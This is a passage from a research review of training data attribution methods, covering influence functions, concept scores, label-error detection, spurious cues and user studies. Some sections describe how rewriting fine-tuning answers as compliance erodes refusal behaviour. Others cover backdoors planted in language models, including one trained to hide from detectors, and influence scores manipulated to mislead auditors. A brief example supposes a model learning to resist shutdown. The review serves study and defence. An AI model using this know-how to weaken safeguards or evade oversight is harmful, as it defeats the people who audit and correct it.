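| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain texts | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

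Random picks would do far worse on facts, because all the sentences removed for facts together made up only 0.6 percent of the mixed texts and 1.2 percent of Wikipedia. So the scores carry information about where the model learned something, but for reflexives and facts most of the top ten sentences lack the property.

BM25 found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on questions, and did worse on everything else. The set-up almost guaranteed the perfect score. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so BM25 searches for sentences with that word, and every sentence containing a reflexive counted as relevant.

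The set-up also explains why BM25 did worse on facts here. Subtracting its score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris", so any sentence that mentions France ranks highly. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

Someone who wants to explain an ordinary output usually has only that output, without an incorrect version to compare it with. Without the comparison, influence scores worked about as well for facts, questions and "there", but much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore". An influence score for "The boy hurt himself" concerns the whole sentence, including "boy" and "hurt", and the comparison focuses it on the reflexive.

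The results for facts are harder to interpret than those for grammar, because removing the sentences had so little effect. The model trained on the mixed texts had learned 113 facts. The second model got 61 of these right and 52 wrong, but it also got 30 facts right that the first model had got wrong. Removing data should not make a model learn new facts, so something else must have changed those 30 answers. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw, for instance, made "Warsaw" a less likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals. The two models were also trained on their data in different orders. Some of the 52 losses may have similar causes, and for those facts an influence function would be wrong to pick out the removed sentences.

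### Errors or indirect evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues looked more closely at the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for individual facts in the Wikipedia model. Only 19 percent of these sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 percent mentioned just one.

Some of these sentences look like errors. Of the top-ten sentences, 22 percent had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight.

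But a sentence that names only one entity can still affect the answer. Suppose a model's score for each possible capital is the sum of how common the name is and how strongly it is linked to the country. Sentences about Warsaw that never mention Poland raise the first term, so they make "Warsaw" a more likely answer to the question about Poland, and also to the question about France. An influence function that ranks these sentences highly is then correct that they affected the output, and the ranking gives the user a reason to doubt that the model has learned much about Poland.

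For grammar, there is better evidence that such texts matter. The sentence "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "The boy hurt himself" is correct, because it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. Linguists call this indirect evidence. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether sentences like this affect what a model learns.

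They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting parameters. For each of 15 points of grammar, the researchers explained the model's *preference* for correct sentences over incorrect ones. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair, their loss is

$$-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-).$$

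This is the logistic regression loss, so pairs that the model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence affect the scores most.

Next, they set aside all the sentences that matched their rules for direct examples of the grammar point. They removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the data, and retrained the model from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order. To see how much of the effect came from choosing sentences by influence, they also retrained it without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

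Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 points of grammar and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. Removing the indirect evidence for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but by only 0.3 on other points.

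The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random sentences did, but they met the structural conditions of the grammar rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For a test of whether "themselves" matches its subject, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Unlike the test sentences, it has no relative clause between the subject and "themselves".

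So a text can lack the property a researcher looks for and still contribute to the model's behaviour. For most of the points of grammar, direct examples made up less than 10 percent of the 60,000 top sentences. Counting direct examples, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, therefore underestimates how often influence scores are right.

The result gives limited support for using influential examples as explanations. It concerns groups of 60,000 sentences, whereas a person reading an explanation would look at perhaps ten. The largest losses were generally on grammar that the models had hardly learned, so removing the sentences may only have shifted a fragile preference for certain test sentences. The result also covers only grammar, for which linguistic theory describes what indirect evidence might look like. Dai and colleagues note that no comparable theory exists for facts, so it is hard to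 tell whether an influential text that doesn't state the fact is meaningful or noise.

### Methods that disagree

If influential texts explain an output, different ways of finding them should give similar lists. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods, each using one of four sources of information: gradients (as influence functions do), the model's internal states, embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning), or word overlap (as BM25 does). The researchers fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then scored 1,000 random texts per model and dataset.

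The rankings of these texts agreed poorly across the four sources, and the correlation between the gradient methods and the embeddings was negligible. Even among methods with the same source, only the two embedding methods ranked texts very similarly. The pattern was much the same for all seven models, so it probably isn't peculiar to one of them.

Some of the reasons are visible in the texts. BM25 often matched instructions that many examples share, such as a request to answer as a certain person. Methods based on gradients, internal states or embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. The subjects differ, but neither kind of answer involves solving a task.

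Schoenegger and Roth argue that rank correlation is too strict, because many uses only require knowing which of two texts matters more. They fitted a small model that used one method's scores to predict which text in a pair another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. When both methods used the same kind of information, the predictions were often more than 75 percent accurate. When they used different kinds, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy.

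This test is more lenient than it looks, because the small model has a separate weight for each test example, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranked the texts in reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so rankings that agree on 75 percent of random pairs have a correlation of 0.5. The researchers report high accuracy in predicting pairs but negligible correlations between influence functions and simpler gradient scores. This is probably because the two methods rank texts similarly for some test examples and in reverse order for others. A user who doesn't know which case applies can't substitute one method for the other.

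Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models without the top texts, so the disagreement doesn't show which methods are wrong. Each list could be right about something different. But someone who reads only one list will get an explanation that depends heavily on the method, and the researchers warn that a dishonest user could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

### Explaining a concept

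A possible reason for unhelpful lists is that users ask about one output when they care about a general behaviour. A user who wants to know why a model gives malicious advice may have only one malicious answer to hand, and that answer also contains words about other things. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the influence formula but replace the loss on the answer with the activity of a concept. Let $a(x)$ be the model's internal state at one layer for input $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in which that state moves when the concept is present. Researchers can find such a direction by training a linear classifier to recognise the concept. Apart from the sign, the score of a training text $z$ is then

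$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

In one example, a model responded to a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and freedom-of-speech laws. The researchers grouped the influential training texts by topic. For ordinary influence functions, the top topics included legal terms and tax relief. For the concept "evil", they included slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality.

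The second list explains something different from the first, so it isn't necessarily a better explanation, even if it looks like one. The output did contain legal language, so ordinary influence functions may have been accurate. Using a concept score also requires naming the concept in advance. Someone who suspects malice will get texts related to malice, and could miss a cause nobody had thought of.

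Kowal and colleagues also checked their rankings by retraining. They used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the rest contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mistakes in mathematics. Training on such data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained model less "evil", as rated by another language model, and Concept Influence reduced this rating more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets.

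A much simpler method that doesn't use gradients often did well too, and it was 20 times as fast. It multiplies the model's internal state on a training text by $v$ to measure how strongly the concept is present in the text. On a set of real conversations, training on the 5 percent of examples that this method rated safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset, and the model followed instructions equally well. But the method sometimes failed on the mathematical mistakes, where the harmful examples don't look evil. Those cases require a method that estimates how training on a text changes the model.

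### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

The experiments by Dai and Kowal and their colleagues suggest that removing influential texts reliably weakens a behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a case where it does not. They fine-tuned four language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each model, they used influence functions to select the 2.5 percent of training examples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5 percent that should most discourage it.

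The examples shown look like good explanations. An encouraging one pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with the answer that a fictional character's number isn't available. In a discouraging one, a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?" is followed by a confident comparison.

But deleting such examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Keeping the questions and rewriting the answers had much larger effects. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

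The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in a 7-billion-parameter model. The next table shows its scores on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and the score without any change was 0.841.

| Change to the training examples | Examples that should encourage refusal | Examples that should discourage it | Random examples |
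|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that should encourage refusal lowered the score, and doubling the weight of those that should discourage it raised the score. The only change that had a large effect was rewriting the examples' answers so that they complied. Choosing the examples by influence made this effect stronger on HarmBench, but not on every test. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, while rewriting those that should discourage refusal lowered it only to 0.471.

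Rewriting a training example should have a larger effect than deleting it. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, and gives a probability of 0.9 to the refusal in a training example. As in logistic regression, the example then pushes the model toward refusal with a strength of 0.1. Deleting the example removes that push. Rewriting the answer as compliance replaces it with a push of 0.9 in the other direction, a total change of 1.

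Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find examples with "behavioral leverage" that deletion and upweighting don't reveal. This is useful to developers who want to change a model, but it is weaker support for an explanation, because rewriting an example's answer teaches the model something new. Rewriting the answer to a question about Alice is an effective way to change what the model learns, but that doesn't show that the original answer taught it to abstain.

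The weak effect of deletion doesn't refute the explanation either. The model may have learned to abstain before fine-tuning, or the other 97.5 percent of the examples may teach the same behaviour. Dai and colleagues may have got clear effects from removing a similar share of the data because their models started from random parameters and learned all their grammar from that data. Similarly, the harmful behaviour in Kowal and colleagues' main experiment came from the fine-tuning data, half of which was harmful.

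### Testing the explanation as well as the score

A list of influential texts becomes an explanation when someone says what the texts have in common, for example that the model learned to resist being shut down from stories about computers that fear shutdown. This claim covers all texts of that kind, including those with low influence scores, so testing it requires removing them all and retraining the model. The comparison should be a model retrained without the same number of otherwise similar texts that are not of that kind.

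If the behaviour weakens much more than in the comparison, and more than unrelated behaviours do, the explanation is right. If removing the top-ranked texts weakens the behaviour but removing the described kind does not, the top-ranked texts do matter, but the reader has misdescribed them. If neither removal has an effect, the list does not explain the behaviour, unless the model had learned it from other data. To rule that out, the test should use behaviours that the model is known to have learned from the data in question, as Sindlinger and colleagues tried to ensure.

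For facts, the most informative experiment would use two copies of the training data. One would omit sentences that name both entities, and the other would omit the same number of influential sentences that name only one. If the second removal did as much damage as the first, the 66 percent would be mostly real evidence. Each version would need several training runs, because one model gained 30 facts after losing data, which shows how much answers can change for other reasons. BM25 and the embedding methods should also be used to select texts for removal, on the same terms, and every method should be given only the model's output, without an incorrect alternative.

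Computation limits how far such tests can go. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of only 67 million parameters each to check their results, and this took most of the about 5,700 hours of processor time they used. Developers could run similar tests on the fine-tuning data of much larger models, but not on all the text from which those models first learned. The clearest finding about scale is that the influential texts for an 810-million-parameter model and a 52-billion-parameter model have little in common, so small models may not be an adequate substitute.

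## Which explanations help people find faults

A developer looking for a fault can often use an explanation that would fail such a test, because they can check whatever it points to. If an influence function wrongly flags an email as mislabelled, the developer can read the email and see that its label is correct. An explanation is useful for this purpose if it leads people to faults they would otherwise miss, without too many false alarms. How well each approach does this depends on the kind of fault.

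### Wrong labels

Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails labeled as spam or not spam and flipped the labels of a random 10 percent. They trained a logistic regression on the words in the emails, then simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects the wrong labels. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random. The result held up over 40 repeats with different flipped labels.

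The simulated person had no test data, so Koh and Liang ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, or self-influence. Least-squares regression shows how this differs from ranking by loss. In least-squares regression, the size of a point's self-influence is proportional to $e^2v$, where $e$ is the model's error on the point and $v$ is the point's leverage. A point with an error of 1 and a leverage of 0.9 scores 0.9, and a point with an error of 2 and a leverage of 0.2 scores 0.8. Ranking by loss would put the second point first. But if each point were left out of training in turn, the model's error would be 10 on the first and 2.5 on the second, so the first point fits the other data much worse. Its error is small only because the model was trained on it. In the same way, a mislabelled email full of unusual words can have a low loss.

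Random flips are the easiest kind of label error to find. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, used TracIn on three image and three tabular datasets to compare four ways of ranking likely errors by influence scores. Self-influence was the best at finding random label errors. It did much worse when all the errors were in a single class, as they might be if labellers kept confusing one animal with another. It also did worse when there were fewer errors, partly because rare errors are harder to find by any method. The worst of the four added up each training point's influence on many other examples, so positive and negative influences cancelled out.

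The method that best predicts the effects of retraining may not be the best at finding wrong labels. Park and colleagues found that TRAK predicted these effects better than influence functions did. But *f-INE* reports that when a fifth of the MNIST digits were deliberately mislabelled, influence functions found more of the errors than TRAK, and TracIn found more than either. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reports better detection than several earlier estimators at every level of label noise it tested, but its method needs a separate set of correctly labelled examples.

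Feature attribution is poorly suited to finding wrong labels in training data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10 percent of the labels flipped. They compared its attribution maps for the mislabeled training images with maps of the same images from a network that had learned the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical, for all the methods they tested, including LIME and a version of SHAP. This makes sense, because the animal is the important part of the picture whichever label the network has learned for it.

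### Training data unlike the data in use

A model can also fail because its training data differ from the cases it is later used on. Koh and Liang created such a fault in a logistic regression that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered about 20,000 patients, with 127 features each. Only 24 were children under ten, and 3 of those had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

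The problem was hard to see from the model's coefficients, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then computed how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child. The four remaining children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned to hospital made the prediction worse, and the fourth made it better. Splitting the influence by feature showed that the "child" feature contributed much of it.

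This example is convincing evidence of what influence functions can add, but the search started from an error somebody had already noticed. A developer with a list of such errors might also have found the problem by sorting them by age. The comparison with coefficients doesn't show whether influence functions work better than that simpler check.

Finding unusual training points without a known error is harder. Myrtakis and colleagues made one class rare in each of their tables, and none of their four rankings could find its members in the two datasets with more than two classes. The rankings also failed to find clothing images mixed in with digits, and images with altered brightness or added stripes. Using scores from early in training might work better. On one of the tables, self-influence found every member of the rare class after the first pass through the data, but the signal disappeared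 when the researchers added up the scores from all ten passes.

Feature attribution can mislead people when a model meets unfamiliar inputs. Adebayo and colleagues gave images of clothing to separate networks trained on clothing, on digits, and on birds and dogs. Many of the attribution maps looked alike across networks, even though most methods ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders from one network to another. Someone who looked only at the maps could easily have missed that a network had not been trained on clothing.

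### Reliance on an irrelevant cue

The fault researchers have studied most is reliance on a cue unrelated to the task, such as the snow behind the wolves. To test whether maps can expose such a cue, the same 2020 study used images with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell sky from bamboo 97 percent of the time with no animal present, and the maps did highlight the backgrounds.

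The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps from one of three gradient methods, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. The median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the backgrounds of the photographs. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the faulty model. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

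Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, extended the comparison to concept methods and influence functions. They trained networks on hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the cue moved more than 85 percent of other images into that class, and sound if every cue moved less than 10 percent.

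When the researchers knew which visible cue to look for, all three approaches could respond to it. For the hospital tag on hand x-rays, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But a sound network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, so the maps could raise a false alarm. Clark and colleagues' 2026 experiment with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs had the same problem.

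The concept method, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines. It detected the tag and the stripes without a false alarm, but it missed the blur. The training images that influence functions ranked highest contained the cue more often when the network was faulty, but only if the test image also contained the cue. A user who didn't know the cue could not choose the right test image or concept.

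A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, tested whether they could use these explanations. The researchers warned a randomly chosen half of the participants about possible irrelevant cues. The next table shows the median ratings, again from 1 to 5. SmoothGrad is an input gradient averaged over several noisy copies of the image.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
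|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. The maps made people doubt it more, but not enough to reject it. The influential images made people without a warning more cautious about both models, so the images did not help anyone tell the two apart.

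*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. However, a score may detect differences that are too subtle for a person to notice.

A developer who already suspects a cue can test it more directly than with any of these explanations, by adding the cue to other images and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to decide which networks were faulty in the first place. Explanations are therefore mainly useful for suggesting cues that nobody has thought of, and the methods did worst at this.

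### Cues in text

Influence functions may help more when the cue is a pattern rather than a visible object. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared them with gradient maps on two tasks for the language model BERT. The tasks were to decide whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence implies another.

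The two methods largely agreed on the film reviews, where influential training reviews often contained the words that the map marked as important in the test review. They disagreed on the sentence pairs. A map can only score single words, but whether one sentence implies another depends on how the words in both sentences relate to each other.

In one test pair, the first sentence was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the second was "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly answered that the first implies the second. The most influential training pairs were about very different topics, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. This suggests that the model relied on shared words instead of understanding the passive voice. Han and colleagues also measured how strongly influence depended on word overlap. The dependence was about five times as strong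 for test pairs designed to have complete overlap as for ordinary pairs.

They warn that a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it. The influential pairs could share the pattern for another reason, for example because they resemble the test pair in several ways. Changing the test sentences and seeing how the predictions change would help show whether the model used the pattern.

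*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a method meant to make such patterns easier to see. The method finds the influential training texts, then highlights the words in them that account for the influence. Bacha and George later used the same idea on images to find the red square on the sheep.

In tweets labelled for toxicity, the researchers saw nothing obvious in the influential training examples alone. The combined method picked out words and symbols such as "white", "is" and the exclamation mark. The researchers then hid each one and counted how often the prediction changed. Hiding "white" changed 33.3 percent of the predictions and hiding the exclamation mark changed 7.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a random word. Ordinary feature attribution also found some useful candidates to check in these tweets.

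The researchers then ran a study with nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing. They planted cues in film reviews, for example by adding one of six neutral adjectives to positive reviews. For each method, a student saw ten misclassified reviews with explanations, could try other texts on the model, and had to name the cue.

| Explanation | Cues identified | Average time |
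|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Feature attribution (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| Both combined | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Most of the students who saw only influential reviews gave up early. Influential examples did not help people in the 2022 image study either. The difference between feature attribution and the combined method could easily be due to chance, because each student used each method only once.

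The combined method doesn't necessarily need influence functions. In a test on pairs of sentences with overlapping words, the researchers checked whether the top highlighted word in the training example appeared in both of its sentences. It did in 72 to 81 percent of cases when they chose training examples by plain similarity, and in 38 to 40 percent when they chose by influence. All versions relied on test examples that contained the cue.

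*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about images. Its method finds the most influential training examples, then splits their influence among concepts inside the model. For one wrong answer, the influential examples and concepts centred on a prominent part of the image that fitted the mistake. This is a plausible explanation, but one case can't show how often the method would lead a developer to the cause.

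### When examples make errors look reasonable

Examples can affect people's judgment even when they don't reveal a fault. In two experiments, Ford, Kenny and Keane's *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) showed 349 people the labels that a network had given to handwritten digits. Some participants also saw the three training digits most similar to each one, by a measure based on the network. They rated wrong labels as slightly more correct than other participants did (1.82 compared with 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and 1.40 compared with 1.24 in the second). The examples did not change ratings of correct labels, and trust in the system depended mainly on how many errors people saw.

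The shift was small, and people still recognised the errors. It may also reflect a better understanding of the network, since mistaking a 6 for a 0 is understandable when the 6 looks like several 0s in the training data. But the shift is a disadvantage if the explanations are meant to get people to report mistakes.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) found that seeing similar training images can help or harm people's ability to judge whether a network's labels are correct. For photographs of everyday objects, people who saw the three nearest training images were right 76 percent of the time, about 3 percentage points more than those who saw attribution maps. For dog breeds, people did worse with the nearest images than with no explanation, and one type of attribution map did similar harm. The nearest images may have misled people because they look convincing even when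 they show the wrong breed.

These two studies used similar examples rather than influential ones. Influential examples can be harder to interpret. In the dog and fish experiment, for instance, a photograph of a dog was among the most helpful training images for recognising a fish.

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They found that developers are the main potential users of training data attribution. The developers wanted stable results that they could adapt to their own hunches, and they generally preferred influence scores for groups of training points to scores for single points.

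More recent work has not settled how much explanations help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence from user studies as mixed and notes that researchers still rely mostly on automatic measures.

### Tampered training data

An attacker who can change the training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when an input contains a certain trigger and behave normally otherwise. Ordinary tests therefore seldom reveal it. Inspecting the data may not reveal tampering either, since Koh and Liang's altered training images looked the same as the originals.

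*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested whether attribution can find tampered training examples after someone has seen the model misbehave. The researchers added a backdoor to 5 percent of 5,000 instruction examples, fine-tuned language models on the full set, and gave each attribution method a prompt that set off the backdoor. Methods based on gradients did poorly, which the researchers attribute to clean and tampered examples differing only in small details. Their own method, which uses the model's internal representations, found the tampered examples almost perfectly.

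*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) addresses a different task, detecting inputs that contain a backdoor trigger while the model is in use. Its attribution-based detector was nearly perfect on three kinds of backdoor in language models. One of these models had been trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine internal states. The method can flag suspicious inputs, but it does not identify the training examples that planted the backdoor.

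As the two results show, whether attribution can find a backdoor depends on the signal the method uses, how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor, and whether the aim is to flag an input or clean the training data. The search in the first study also began with a prompt that set off the backdoor, and a developer may never come across such a prompt.

### Manipulated influence scores

The discussion so far has assumed that whoever computes influence scores wants them to be accurate, but some people may gain by distorting them. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that an adversary can systematically manipulate the scores for logistic regression models, both on image features and on standard tabular datasets used to study fairness. Models can similarly be built to mislead LIME and SHAP.

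An influence score depends on the trained parameters as well as the data, and the same training point can have different scores in models with similar accuracy. This matters for audits because the company under audit usually trains the model. Suppose an auditor uses influence scores to find the training data behind an unfair pattern of loan decisions. If the company supplies both the model and the scores, the auditor has little reason to trust the result. The auditor could detect false scores by recomputing them from the company's model, but could not detect this way that the company had trained the model to produce misleading scores. A stronger check would be to retrain with and without a suspect group of data, using a procedure the company does not control.

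Payment creates a similar incentive. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that surveys of the field list data pricing, auditing and debugging among the uses of attribution. A company that pays data owners according to influence could benefit from lowering some owners' scores, and an owner could benefit from raising their own.

Payments based on single points can be unfair even if everyone is honest. If two owners held the two copies of the point (0, 1) in the earlier example, payments based on removing one copy at a time would cover only half of what the copies contributed together. Scores can also change when the training data are reshuffled, so an owner's payment could depend partly on chance.

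### Matching the method to the fault

| Fault | Best-supported approach | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Self-influence, followed by a check of the flagged examples | Mostly random errors that researchers planted |
| Training data unlike the data in use | Influence on a known error | One planted case, with no comparison against sorting the errors by group |
| A visible cue that someone already suspects | Adding or removing the cue, or a concept test | Concept tests missed a subtle cue such as blur |
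| An unknown cue | Feature attribution, possibly combined with training data attribution | A study with nine participants |
| Tampered training data | Attribution based on internal representations, starting from a triggered output | Requires an example of the misbehaviour |

The evidence on composition methods is too limited to place them in the table. A concept bottleneck may help people find faults in the named concepts, but leakage could let a hospital tag affect those concepts without the model displaying it. Exact formulas such as OpenBox's would show any weight the model puts on the tag's pixels, but the user would have to notice it among hundreds of coefficients.

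The studies that asked people to find faults using different kinds of explanation date from 2020 to 2022 and used image classifiers or BERT. Backdoor tests from 2025 and 2026 used newer language models but measured automatic detection. They show that some methods can pick out a tampered example. A developer who doesn't yet know that anything is wrong has a harder task, and there is little evidence about which explanation would help them with current language models.
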